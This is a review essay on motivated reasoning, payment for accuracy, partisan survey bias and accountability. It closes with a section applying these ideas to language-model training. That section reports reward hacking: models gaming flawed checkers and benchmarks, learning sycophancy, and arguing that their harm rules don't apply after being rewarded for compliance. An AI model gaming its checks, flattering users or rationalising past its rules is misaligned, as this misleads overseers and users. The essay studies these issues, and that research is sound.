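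Some research on persuasion studies people who have reason both to be accurate and to want a particular answer. In a typical study, students read a proposal they dislike, such as a tuition increase, and only some of them expect it to affect them. Those students have more reason to work out whether the policy is a good one, and also more reason to want it to be a bad one. Kunda reports that they read more carefully than the other students. Weak arguments for the proposal persuade them less, which would follow from either goal, but strong arguments persuade them more. If their extra effort only went into finding excuses to reject the proposal, strong arguments should have persuaded them less.

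Kunda replied that these students might still be biased, since most of the studies didn't compare them with equally careful readers who would welcome the increase. An experiment by Howard-Pitney, Borgida and Omoto did include arguments for and against raising the drinking age to 21. People who considered the issue important thought harder about both sides, and a larger share of their thoughts about arguments against their own view were hostile. Effort and bias increased together, as Kunda would expect. However, these people already held more extreme views, and the issue affected them personally, so they probably also had a stronger wish for one answer. That wish, rather than the extra effort, may have caused the extra bias.

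In *Motivated Cognitive Processing and Attitude-Change*, Lundgren and Prislin (1998) gave some of their 63 participants a strong motive to be accurate and others a strong motive to defend an attitude. Both of these groups thought extensively about the issue, the first objectively and the second with a bias. This supports one part of Kunda's reasoning, that effort serves whatever goal a person has. The experiment didn't test what happens when someone with an attitude to defend also gains a reason to be accurate, because each participant had one motive or the other.

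Competitive debaters come close to meeting the conditions of her conjecture, because they have arguments ready and want their side to look right. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) surveyed debaters at international competitions, where organisers randomly assign each team to argue for or against a motion shortly before the debate. Debaters on the two sides should therefore have started with the same opinions on average. But they came to hold factual beliefs that suited their own side and to feel more confident in its position, even though the researchers paid them to report their beliefs truthfully. Neither a tenfold increase in the payment nor an hour of hearing the other side's arguments removed the effect. It was smaller than in laboratory studies, perhaps because experienced debaters are used to arguing positions they don't hold.

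These results count against both predictions as general rules. Higher rewards for accuracy usually make people try harder but leave most of the bias in place. When rewards do change the bias, they reduce it, and this happens where people can get better evidence and are willing to use it. The more common prediction therefore has more support than Kunda's, though only for a limited range of situations. Her conjecture remains plausible for people who have plenty of time and a large supply of arguments. A fair test would randomly assign both the answer people want and the reward, and announce the reward before people start looking for arguments, so that it could affect the search.

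### Being fair and considering the opposite

If the problem is how people use their effort, telling them how to use it should help. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) found this in *Considering the opposite*. When people rated research that contradicted their views, telling them to imagine the opposite result corrected a bias that telling them to be fair did not.

In a second experiment, the researchers compared the two instructions when people were testing a hunch about someone's personality. Telling people to consider the opposite again corrected the bias more than telling them to be fair. Writing the materials so that the opposite possibility was easy to notice also worked, even without the instruction. Participants were therefore unlikely to be merely trying to please the researchers. The instruction to be fair also corrected the bias less, even though it was a much plainer hint about what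 the researchers hoped to see.

Kunda describes the same pattern in judgements where people have little or no stake. Asking people to be accurate does little to reduce hindsight bias, but the bias shrinks when they have to explain how events might have turned out differently. In another study, people answered general knowledge questions and became less confident after listing reasons they might be wrong. Listing reasons they might be right didn't change their confidence, apparently because they had already thought of those reasons.

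This fits Kunda's suggestion that wanting a particular answer may do little more than prompt people to ask a leading question. It would also explain why paying people to be accurate so often fails. A reader who wants to be accurate will go over the study again, but she will probably ask once more whether its methods have flaws, and find the same ones. Even when offered a bonus, she still has to think of asking how those flaws would have struck her if she had liked the result.

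## Paying for correct answers about politics

In the experiments described so far, researchers offered money in the hope that people would reason better. In a political survey, money may also get people to say what they already believe. Surveys don't normally penalise wrong answers, so a Republican who knows unemployment fell under a Democratic president can say it rose, just to support her side. Political scientists call this cheerleading.

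*You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) describes a survey from 1988, the last year of Ronald Reagan's presidency, in which researchers asked Americans whether unemployment had improved since 1980. The rate had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5%, but only about 30% of strong Democrats said it had improved, compared with more than 80% of strong Republicans. Many scholars have taken differences like this to mean that the two parties' supporters can't agree on facts. If the Democrats who answered incorrectly knew the right answer but were expressing support for their party, a small reward for accuracy should have changed what many of them said. If they sincerely believed their answers, it might have had little effect, since rewards for accuracy usually don't eliminate most wishful thinking.

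### Small payments for economic facts

Prior and colleagues surveyed representative samples of Americans during George W. Bush's presidency, with 618 people in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008. Each survey had five questions about economic facts, such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the share of people without health insurance. Some participants could earn $1 per correct answer in 2004 and $2 in 2008. Short time limits made it hard to look anything up.

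The researchers sorted the wrong answers by which party they suited. A wrong answer suited Republicans if it made the economy look healthier than it was. Without payment, 39.6% of answers were errors that suited the participant's own party and 28.1% were errors that suited the other party, a difference of 11.5 points. With payment, the difference was 6.1 points. Payment therefore removed nearly half of the bias, although given the margin of error, the reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to about ten points.

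In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) found larger effects in two similar experiments, which also covered the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Bullock and Lenz (2019) report in *Partisan Bias in Surveys* that in the first experiment, lottery entries worth about 17 cents per correct answer reduced the gap between the average Democratic and Republican answers from 12% of the answer scale to 5%. In the second, direct payments of 10 cents to $1 per correct answer reduced the gap from 15% to 6%, and paying the full dollar removed about 80% of it.

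Bullock and colleagues also paid some people to admit that they didn't know. "Don't know" made up 15% of answers when it earned nothing, and 46% when people could earn up to $1 for a correct answer and up to 33 cents for "don't know". At the highest rates, the party gap disappeared. At those rates, guessing pays better only if a person thinks her answer has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. Much of the original gap therefore probably came from people who had very little confidence in their answers. Some of them may still have leaned towards their party's answer, but too weakly to choose it over the payment for "don't know", so the results wouldn't show it.

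### What a smaller gap can mean

Payment may have led people to report what they believed instead of cheering for their party. It may also have made them think more carefully, or led them to give whatever answer they expected the researchers to count as correct.

A Democrat who had no idea of the unemployment rate in 2004 might reason that it must be high because Republicans were in power. She isn't lying, because she has no better answer in mind. Bullock and Lenz call this congenial inference, a term that also covers searching one's memory mainly for facts that suit one's party. If offered $1 for a correct answer, she might notice that her rule is unreliable and think again. Her rule needn't even come from a directional goal. If she believes that Republicans manage the economy badly, a high figure is her best guess. Payment could change her answer in all of these cases, so we can't tell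 from the smaller gap alone which of them is typical.

If people had known the right answers and held them back, payment should have increased the share of correct answers. It did in Prior and colleagues' first survey, from 31.5% to 37.2%. In the second, the share rose only from 33.2% to 35.7%, which could easily be due to chance.

Some participants in the second survey received no money but read that it was "really important" to answer as accurately as they could. Their bias fell from 9.9 points to 3.4, as much as the paid group's, but they gave almost exactly as many correct answers as people who had read no appeal. They made fewer errors that favoured their own party and more that favoured the other. This looks more like people distrusting their first guess and overcorrecting than people revealing answers they had been hiding, although each change was only about three points. Other researchers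 have found no clear effect from such appeals.

Money and appeals reduced bias among participants who knew more about politics but made no difference to those who knew little. The more knowledgeable participants were more biased than the others only when they had no such incentives. This pattern fits both more honest answers and more careful thought, since either would require knowing some facts. For half of the second sample, the questions named President Bush. The incentives had roughly half as much effect in that group, as one would expect if his name strengthened the wish to defend or attack him, but that difference too could be due to chance.

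Better evidence of cheerleading comes from a question that requires no knowledge. Schaffner and Luks showed people photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations, without saying what they were, and asked which showed more people. According to Bullock and Lenz, 15% of Trump voters picked the smaller crowd, compared with 2% of Clinton voters. It is hard to see how anyone could have reasoned their way to that answer.

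Cheerleading seems to explain much less of the professed belief in the rumour that Obama is a Muslim. Adam Berinsky gave people a list of statements and asked only how many they believed, so that nobody had to admit believing any particular one. By comparing answers to lists with and without the rumour, he estimated that 37% of Republicans believed it, compared with 44% who said they did when asked directly. The method is imprecise, but it suggests that most of these people meant what they said. In another test, Berinsky let people finish the survey five minutes early if they rejected the rumour, and 42% of Republicans still endorsed it.

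Some people also act on partisan beliefs when doing so is against their own interests. Bullock and Lenz describe a study of mutual-fund managers who favoured companies run by supporters of their own party, though this lowered their returns. Republicans have also been less likely than Democrats to enrol in health insurance under Obama's Affordable Care Act. These choices are hard to dismiss as cheering for a party, but they may reflect dislike of the other party more than mistaken beliefs.

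Paid participants might have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, assuming that academics would count liberal answers as correct. If so, payment should have changed answers most when the truth suited Democrats. In the experiments by Bullock and colleagues, payment reduced the partisan gap by 7 points on those questions and by 12 points when the truth suited Republicans. This is evidence against that explanation, but it is limited because only seven questions clearly favoured one party.

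### Claims that the parties are still disputing

Peterson and Iyengar (2021), in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior*, used claims that were in dispute at the time. Dolan (2020), in *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading*, reports that 2,700 people judged whether, for example, millions of people had voted illegally in 2016 or 40% of American gun sales involved no background check. Before each judgment, they chose an article to read from one of five sources: one left-leaning, one right-leaning, one with specialist expertise and two mainstream. Paying for correct answers reduced the party gap only slightly and did not change which sources people chose.

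In the experiment with coloured dots, money reduced bias among some of the people who were willing to count. Here, money didn't make people more likely to choose an expert source, even though doing so took only one click. They may not have seen that source as better evidence. Someone who trusts her usual news source will choose it whether she wants the truth or wants to hear that she is right. The choices seemed genuine, because they matched the political slant of what people normally read, among the 855 participants who let the researchers track their browsing.

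Peterson and Iyengar repeated the design in July 2020 with 1,447 Democrats and Republicans and added questions about COVID-19, on which a mistaken belief could endanger a person's health. *Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment* reports that, without payment, the parties' rates of correct answers still differed by an average of 29 percentage points on COVID-19 and 32 points on issues such as immigration and voter fraud. Offering $1 per correct answer raised accuracy by only 3 points on COVID-19 and 4 points on the other issues.

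### True news from the other side

*Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* (Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments on news headlines with 3,364 Americans. Participants saw eight true and eight false headlines, each in the format of a Facebook post, and judged whether each was accurate. In an earlier test, Democrats had found four of the true headlines and four of the false ones more believable than Republicans had, and Republicans had found the other eight more believable than Democrats had. One false headline that appealed to Democrats was about a White House chef who quit because Trump ate only fast food.

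Rathje and colleagues told some participants they could earn a bonus for correctly judging whether headlines were true, as determined by non-partisan fact-checkers. Getting 13 headlines right earned 50 cents, and getting 15 right earned a dollar. In the first experiment, with 462 people, the paid group got 11.0 right on average and the unpaid group 10.4. The researchers measured partisan bias as the number of headlines favoring a participant's own side that the participant called true, minus the number favoring the other side. Payment reduced this bias by 31%, from 1.91 to 1.31. In the second experiment, it fell by 27%.

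Most of the change came from true headlines that favoured the other political side. In the first experiment, unpaid participants believed 38% of these and paid participants believed 52%. Across the four experiments, payment increased belief in all eight true headlines and didn't significantly reduce belief in any of the false ones. Rathje and colleagues suspected that people were reacting to the names of news outlets, since true stories more often come from outlets people recognise. In the third experiment, they removed the names for some participants. The effects of payment looked smaller when the names were missing, but the experiment was too small to show whether the difference was real.

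Unpaid conservatives got 9.3 headlines right, compared with 10.9 for unpaid liberals. Paid conservatives got 10.1. Rathje and colleagues describe this as closing about half of the gap, but liberals also did better when paid, so the gap between paid conservatives and paid liberals shrank by less than half.

The second experiment, with 998 people, also tested the effect of a social goal. Some participants could earn up to a dollar by identifying which articles members of their party would like if they shared them on social media. They answered this question about each headline just before judging whether it was accurate. Another group could earn both this bonus and the one for accuracy.

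| Bonus offered | Headlines judged correctly, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0 |
| For accuracy | 11.0 |
| For knowing what allies would like | 9.8 |
| For both | 10.4 |

Overall, having to think about their allies made people less accurate, although the difference between 9.8 and 10.0 could be due to chance. It also made them more willing to share stories that suited their party, whether true or false. Rathje and colleagues conclude that social goals interfere with accuracy.

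However, the bonus for pleasing allies didn't make people's judgements of truth more partisan, which a directional goal would be expected to do. In effect, it rewarded them for accurately judging what their friends would like, not for believing anything. A person can see that her friends would love a story and also see that it is false. The bonus may have harmed people's judgement of the headlines mainly by distracting them from whether the headlines were true.

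Because fact-checkers' verdicts determined which answers were correct, participants who distrusted fact-checkers could have earned the bonus by guessing what they would say. In the fourth experiment, with 983 people, Rathje and colleagues therefore gave one group a message instead of money. They told this group that most people value accuracy, that sharing false stories can damage one's reputation, and that participants would get feedback on their accuracy. The group believed 44% of the true headlines that suited the other side. The paid group believed 49%, and people who received neither the message nor money believed 35%. Few participants admitted to answering against their beliefs for money.

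These findings make it unlikely that guessing explains the whole effect, but it could explain part of it. The message didn't significantly reduce partisan bias overall, and participants who wanted good feedback still had some reason to consider how the researchers would mark their answers.

### Claims nobody has heard before

In *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024) argue that earlier experiments overstated the effect of payment because they used claims that had already circulated. Participants may have known the official figure or seen a fact-check, and payment gave them a reason to answer accordingly. With a new claim, they have to rely on their general view of the world.

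Stein and colleagues took 20 politically sensitive findings from academic journals, summarised each in a tweet-length message and reversed half of them to make them false. Across three studies, 1,344 liberals and conservatives decided whether to "share" each message as true or "discard" it. In the first study, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct decision and lost 10 cents for each mistake. These incentives reduced partisan bias by about a third. In the second, the researchers raised the amount to $1.50, but bias fell by only about a fifth. The remaining bias cost participants an average of $7.20 each.

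The third study tested whether people relied on their politics only when they had no idea whether a message was true. Participants could now discard a message without gaining or losing money. In one version, they earned 50 cents for sharing a true message and lost $1.50 for sharing a false one, so it made sense to share only messages that seemed at least 75% likely to be true. If people had only been guessing, they should have discarded nearly every message and the partisan difference should have almost vanished, but more than half of it remained. In the experiments by Bullock and colleagues, a safe option had eliminated the gap. Partisans apparently knew that they were guessing about economic figures and wars but felt fairly sure about research findings they had never seen.

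Stein and colleagues' results are close to those of Rathje and colleagues, though the two groups seem to contradict each other. Rathje and colleagues emphasise the roughly 30% of the bias that payment removed, while Stein and colleagues emphasise the 66% to 78% that remained. The table compares the experiments, with gaps in percentage points.

| Experiment | Payment | Gap without payment | Gap with payment | Share removed |
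|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior and colleagues, both surveys | $1 or $2 per answer | 11.5 | 6.1 | 47% |
| Bullock and colleagues, first | Lottery worth about 17 cents per answer | 12 | 5 | 56% |
| Bullock and colleagues, second | 10 cents to $1 per answer | 15 | 6 | 60% |
| Rathje and colleagues, first | Up to $1 in total | 24 | 16 | 31% |
| Rathje and colleagues, second | Up to $1 in total | 22 | 16 | 27% |
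| Stein and colleagues, first | 10 cents gained or lost per message | 27 | 18 | 34% |
| Stein and colleagues, second | $1.50 gained or lost per message | 31 | 24 | 22% |

The researchers measured the gap in different ways, so the comparison is rough, but payment removed about 5 to 9 points in every case. The percentages differ largely because the gaps for headlines and research findings were about twice as large to begin with. Perhaps a modest amount of cheering and careless guessing affects most political surveys, while the amount of sincere disagreement depends much more on the topic.

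Familiarity may partly explain why the effect of payment differs by topic. Someone who has heard the unemployment rate on the news can recall it if she tries, but trying won't help her recall a research finding she has never come across. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, though, because the claim about illegal votes was very well known and payment still made little difference in Peterson and Iyengar's experiment. Payment also didn't reduce belief in false headlines that had already circulated, whereas in the first study by Stein and colleagues it reduced belief in agreeable false messages from 52% to 42%.

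Whether both sides accept the same authority may matter more than familiarity. Most people would probably accept the official unemployment figure as the correct answer, but no source on voter fraud is as widely accepted. None of these experiments varied familiarity while keeping everything else the same, as a proper test would.

Most of the disagreement that remains when people are paid for correct answers is probably sincere. Stein and colleagues accept that some participants may have been guessing what social scientists believe. If so, the participants' real disagreement was larger than the results show. But sincere disagreement needn't come from wanting a particular answer, since people with different prior beliefs would also disagree.

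### Partisans as fact-checkers

Strong partisan feelings don't always make people worse at recognising falsehoods. Martel, Allen and colleagues suggest in *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation* that partisan and accuracy goals may operate independently, and that having both can be useful when social media companies rely on volunteers to flag misleading posts.

Suppose flagging a post takes enough effort that a volunteer will do it only if the benefit to her is more than 5. Exposing a falsehood is worth 4 to her, and discrediting the other party is worth 2. She will flag only false posts that favour the other party, because only those give her both benefits, for a total of 6. Her flags will be one-sided but all correct. Without her partisan goal, she would flag nothing. If discrediting the other party were worth 6 to her, she would also flag true posts that favour it.

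Martel and colleagues asked 2,380 Americans to flag false headlines in a simulated news feed and explain each choice. They also analysed data from Community Notes, the volunteer fact-checking system on X. People who were more politically motivated flagged more content and were more biased against the other side, but they were at least as good as others at flagging false content rather than true content.

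The researchers didn't assign political motivation at random, so something else about these people may explain their accuracy. The survey measured political motivation partly by political knowledge, which could itself help people recognise false stories. The instructions also asked everyone to look for falsehoods, which would have encouraged an accuracy goal. Volunteers who mostly check their opponents will miss many of their own side's falsehoods, so a system like this needs active volunteers from both parties.

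## Having to justify a judgement to others

Besides using money, psychologists can make mistakes matter more by telling participants that they will have to justify their judgement to someone. They call this pressure accountability and usually intend it to create an accuracy goal. But it can create a directional goal if the audience wants something other than the right answer.

Suppose a loan officer has to recommend whether her bank should lend money to a bakery, and then explain her recommendation to her manager. If she knows that he wants the bank to lend more, recommending the loan will please him whether or not the bakery can repay it. This gives her a reason to want one conclusion whatever the truth is, which makes her goal directional.

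If she doesn't know what he thinks, he might object to either recommendation. He might ask why she overlooked the bakery's debts, or why she turned away a good customer. To be ready for both questions, she has to look into both possibilities, so her wish to satisfy him works much like an accuracy goal.

Now suppose the manager asks her to explain her advice after the bank has followed it and granted the loan. She would like to conclude that the loan was a good idea, even if it wasn't. Her goal is directional again, but this time it doesn't depend on what the manager thinks.

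### Three responses to an audience

Philip Tetlock's 1985 model of accountability predicts three responses to having to justify a judgement. People who know the audience's view and haven't yet committed to a position tend to adopt that view, which saves them the work of weighing the arguments. If they don't know the audience's view, they look for objections to their own position before anyone else can raise them, which Tetlock calls preemptive self-criticism. Once they have committed to a position, they mostly think of reasons why they were right, which he calls defensive bolstering.

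Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested these predictions by asking 325 participants about affirmative action, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Some participants believed their answers were confidential. Others were told at the start that they would have to justify their opinions in a recorded conversation with another participant. The researchers described this partner as liberal or conservative, or gave no description. Half the participants wrote down their thoughts before rating each policy, and the other half gave their ratings first.

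Two scorers rated the complexity of the written thoughts from 1 to 7. A participant who wrote only that capital punishment is barbaric got a 1. One who was disgusted by some crimes but also worried about executing an innocent person got a 3. To get a 5, a participant had to connect such points, for example by supporting the death penalty only for vicious crimes where guilt is certain. The table gives the averages, with policies rated on a scale where 7 is the most liberal.

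| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, ratings first | Liberal rating, thoughts first | Liberal rating, ratings first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

People thought in more complex ways when they expected an audience whose views they didn't know, but only if they hadn't yet rated the policies. Among those who had, everyone who expected a conversation wrote simpler thoughts than people whose answers were confidential. Taking a position in private made no difference by itself, so the simpler thinking came from having to defend the position to someone.

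Participants who wrote down their thoughts before rating the policies also shifted towards a partner whose views they knew. They shifted less towards the conservative partner, perhaps because most of them leaned liberal. Participants who had to rate the policies straight away didn't shift, although Tetlock and colleagues had expected people to do so almost automatically. Those who wrote first seem to have shifted because they had time to imagine how their partner saw the issue. Their written thoughts had moved in the same direction, but this accounted for only part of the change in their ratings, so some people may have changed what they said more than what they believed.

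In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock used the term "elastic-band shifts" for cases where people return to their old view once the audience has gone. The 1989 experiment can't show how common these shifts were, because the researchers didn't ask for people's opinions again afterwards.

Scores also remained low despite the gain in complexity. Even the highest-scoring group averaged about 2, below the score for mentioning two competing considerations without connecting them. Questions about tuition or the death penalty have no agreed correct answer, so the experiment doesn't show that more complex thinking brought anyone closer to the truth.

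Similar responses appear in settings closer to working life. Tetlock and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw in which people managed a failing policy. Participants were most likely to put more resources into it when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board. A loan officer in that position might lend the bakery more money, since its collapse would prove her wrong.

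In Brown's (1999) *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. The staff knew their colleagues' tastes, as employees usually do, so an audience with unknown views may be much rarer at work than in the laboratory.

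### Finding out before or after seeing the evidence

Tetlock also varied when people learned that they would have to justify their judgements. In a 1983 experiment, participants judged guilt in a simulated murder trial. People tend to give too much weight to the evidence they read first, but participants who expected to justify their verdict showed less of this bias. Kunda reports that in this experiment and in Tetlock's 1985 experiment on attributing behaviour to character, the bias shrank only if participants were told before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their judgement. Telling them after they saw the evidence, but before they gave their judgement, had no effect.

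In *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, Tetlock and Kim found the same pattern when they asked people to predict others' answers to a personality test. Accountability made the predictions more accurate, and people's confidence in them better calibrated, only if people knew about it before they read the first set of answers. Unlike the policy questions, this task had right answers, so it is better evidence that accountability can improve judgement.

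Kunda takes the timing result as a sign that accountability gave people an accuracy goal and not just a wish to look good. Someone who only wants to appear careful can tone down her answer at the last moment, so telling people late that they would have to justify their judgement should have worked too. Accountability apparently helped by changing how people took in the evidence.

The people who found out late may have cared just as much about being right but been unable to go back over what they had read, like the participants who couldn't look at a striped patch again. Or they may already have formed an opinion and preferred to defend it. Letting people reread the evidence could help distinguish these explanations. Suppose the loan officer learns that she must explain her recommendation only after she has read the bakery's file. Rereading it should help if she missed something the first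 time, but if she has already made up her mind, she may reread it mainly to find support for her opinion.

### Which kinds of accountability help

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research and asked when accountability reduces a bias, when it has no effect and when it makes the bias worse. They concluded that people are most likely to think hard and self-critically if they learn that they will be accountable before they form an opinion, and if they don't know the audience's views. It also helps if the audience

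- wants accuracy,
- is more interested in how people reach a judgement than in which judgement they reach,
- knows the subject reasonably well, and
- has a legitimate reason for asking.

Most of these conditions make it hard to satisfy the audience without being right. If the manager knows nothing about bakeries, for example, a fluent but poor argument may satisfy him. The last condition matters for a different reason, which is that a loan officer who thinks her manager has no business asking may resent the question and put little effort into the answer.

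Meeting the main conditions doesn't guarantee better judgement. The students who predicted Robert's grades knew in advance that they would be interviewed and had no past position to defend, yet accountability increased the dilution effect.

Accountability can reduce some directional biases. According to Sedikides and Herbst (2002), people flatter themselves less when they expect to explain and defend their opinion of themselves, because the prospect draws their attention to their weaknesses. However, most people know that audiences dislike boasting, so some of this modesty could be a shift towards a view that participants assumed their audience held.

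Researchers have run many more experiments since the 1980s. A systematic review by Aleksovska and colleagues (2019) found 266 experiments on accountability in research up to 2016. Reviewers' conclusions are still mixed. Hall and colleagues (2015) list harms of accountability, including more age stereotyping and flawed performance evaluations, but they rely on Lerner and Tetlock on the question of whether it reduces biases.

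### Judging people by their method or their results

A manager can ask a loan officer to explain how she reached her recommendation, or judge her by whether the borrower repays. Researchers call the first process accountability and the second outcome accountability. In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) report that people in laboratory experiments mostly make better judgements under process accountability. They are less likely to let money already spent keep them in a failing investment, and their probability estimates are better calibrated. One explanation is that being judged by results adds stress without telling people how to do better.

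Patil and colleagues doubt that these experiments were a fair comparison. Participants judged by their method usually didn't know which methods the researchers considered good, so in effect they faced an audience with unknown views, whereas those judged by results often knew the standard they had to meet. The researchers also tended to promise the first group an interview about their thinking, which may have made them feel respected, while the second group often got only a bonus for accuracy. Either difference could have produced the advantage.

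In real organisations, people usually know what counts as good method. A loan officer whose manager only checks that she followed the bank's manual can fill in every form correctly and still recommend a bad loan. She has no reason to prefer one conclusion, but she also has little reason to care which is right.

In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) compared the two systems over ten months in a forecasting tournament. They randomly assigned 1,850 people to be judged by method, by results or by both. Participants could forecast up to 137 world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date, and update their forecasts as often as they liked. All of them first took a 90-minute forecasting course.

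For the group judged by method, half of the score came from habits that had gone with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often and linking to sources. The other half came from other forecasters, who rated how useful their explanations were and how well they applied the course. The group judged by results got a Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened. On a question with two possible answers, someone who gives 75% to the correct one scores

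$$(1 - 0.75)^2 + (0 - 0.25)^2 = 0.125$$

A perfect forecast scores 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.5.

Chang and colleagues averaged the forecasts within each group. The averages scored 0.28 for people judged by results, 0.30 for those judged by both and 0.33 for those judged by method. The groups differed less when forecasters were scored individually. People judged by results had no advantage on early-season questions but gained one later, which suggests they learned more from experience. They also received regular accuracy scores, while the group judged by method learned what had happened but got detailed scores only at the end. Better feedback may explain some of their advantage.

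A group with no accountability did much worse, at 0.41. But Chang and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to it from the same pool, and its members received no training or feedback, so the size of that gap is weak evidence about the effect of accountability itself.

People judged on their method wrote more persuasive explanations than people judged on results. Readers changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the times they saw an explanation from the first group, compared with 8.2% for the second. When readers changed their forecasts, their accuracy improved by about the same amount with either kind of explanation. This is roughly what one would expect when half the score depends on whether other people find an explanation useful.

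The tournament suited outcome accountability because it had many questions with clear answers. The manager can learn far less from a single loan. If the loan officer correctly estimates that the bakery has a 10% chance of defaulting, recommending the loan may be sensible, even though one in ten such loans will default. The manager also never learns whether the applicants she turned down would have repaid. If he judges her only by the number of defaults, he gives her a directional goal, because she then has a reason to refuse doubtful applicants whether or not they are good risks.

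A Brier score for her stated probabilities would be fairer. If she believes that the chance of default is *p* but reports *b*, she should expect a score of

$$2(b - p)^2 + 2p(1 - p)$$

The first term is zero only if she reports what she believes. If she reports her honest estimate of 20%, she expects to score 0.32, but if she reports 5% to please a manager who likes lending, she expects 0.365. The second term doesn't depend on what she reports, but it is largest when *p* is 50%, so she can still improve her average by choosing applicants whose prospects are easy to predict.

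Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, warn that intelligence analysts might raise their accuracy scores in the same way, by making more easy forecasts. They also describe managers at the food company Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year. The managers produced steady growth by changing the timing of shipments and paying early for services, at a cost to the company. Rules about method can limit such tricks, and some financial firms combine the two systems. Their staff earn more for better returns but can lose their jobs for making too much money by taking forbidden risks.

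## Which training signals resemble which goal

A loan officer whose manager scores her forecasts has a reason to want them to be accurate. A language model rewarded for correct answers need not have a similar motive, because the reward is only a rule for adjusting the model and may not become one of its goals. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued this in a 2022 essay and defends it again in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*. On Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A robot rewarded for each piece of rubbish it puts in a bin may just become more inclined to pick up rubbish when there is some nearby.

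The comparison with human goals therefore means only that a training signal can push a model's reasoning in the same direction as a goal would push a person's. Rewarding only correct answers makes reasoning that leads to them more common, while rewarding one particular conclusion favors any reasoning that reaches it, whether or not it is sound. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) reports that one-sided reasoning can emerge in ordinary reward training even when no part of the reward depends on the reasoning.

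### Changing the correct answer

The truth-reversal test for goals also works for training signals. Here the test is whether a different output would earn the reward if the correct answer were different. Suppose a model has to say whether a number is prime. The correct answer is "no" for 391, which equals 17 × 23, and "yes" for 397. A grader with an answer key rewards those answers, while a grader that rewards "yes" for both numbers pushes the model towards one conclusion.

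| Training signal | Would a different correct answer change what earns the reward? | Closest goal |
|---|---|---|
| Checked answers | Yes, if the check is sound | Accuracy |
| Scores for stated confidence | Yes, if the check is sound | Accuracy |
| Human preference labels | Only if raters can tell, and care | Mixed |
| Rewards for always complying or always refusing | No | Directional |
| Rewards for following a safety policy | Depends on the grader | Mixed |
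| Rewards for agreeing with the user | No | Directional |
| Rewards for format or length | No, but no answer is favoured | Usually neither |
| Imitation of another model | Depends on the examples | Depends on the examples |

Automatic grading can be wrong even when it uses an answer key. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of grading errors. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct, but the checkers reject 7% to 14% of correct answers, often because of how the answers are formatted. Tests of computer code more often err by accepting wrong answers. In one study, an automated attacker allowed repeated attempts found an incorrect fix that passed the tests on 28.5% of the software tasks sampled.

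Random errors in a checker weaken the training signal but don't favor any particular kind of response. If the checker wrongly accepts responses with a certain feature, though, it in effect adds a second reward for that feature, whether or not the answer is correct. In an experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, a model trained on arithmetic with a clean checker ended up answering 85.6% of problems correctly. When the checker also accepted wrong responses containing the word "python", the model ended up answering 0.6% correctly.

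A check on the final answer also rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer. One logic benchmark asked models to infer a general rule, but its checker tested only the labels they predicted. On up to 74% of the hard tasks, one trained model listed labels instead of finding a rule. The reward did depend on whether the labels were correct, but the benchmark's designers wanted to test whether models could infer the rule.

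A grader can also score a model's stated confidence. Suppose the reward is one minus the squared error, a version of the Brier score. A model that gives a 90% probability that a number is prime scores 0.99 if it is prime and 0.19 if it isn't, so the best probability to state depends on the truth. A reward for sounding confident would not depend on the truth, because it would be the same for 391, which isn't prime, and 397, which is.

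The grader's confidence can also serve as the reward. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes training a small model on mathematics problems with a judge model that had no answer key but gave well-calibrated probabilities. The small model did about as well as when it was trained with the key. When trained only on problems it had mostly failed at first, it still improved with the judge, but less than with the key. A judge like this can reward accuracy only where it can recognise a correct answer.

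Rewards for always complying with requests, or for always refusing them, are directional. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), models that earned rewards for answering harmful requests came to argue that their rules against harm didn't apply. A reward for agreeing with the user is also directional, although it favours different conclusions with different users. If a user believes that both 391 and 397 are prime, the model earns the reward by saying that both are, even though only 397 is. The model is then in much the same position as a person who must justify a judgement to an audience whose views she knows.

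Rewards for format or length usually favour neither right nor wrong answers, so they are closer to nondirectional motives such as the need for closure or the wish to save effort. But a length penalty becomes directional if a refusal takes one sentence and a helpful answer takes ten, because it then favours refusing.

Judging a training signal by whether it makes a model more accurate can be misleading. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) discusses findings that one family of models improved on standard mathematics tests even when the rewards were random, depended only on format or went to incorrect answers. Some of these models may have seen the test problems before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes training one of these models on randomly generated calculations, which it couldn't have memorised. Only correct rewards steadily improved its performance, and rewarding the reverse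 of the right answers made performance collapse.

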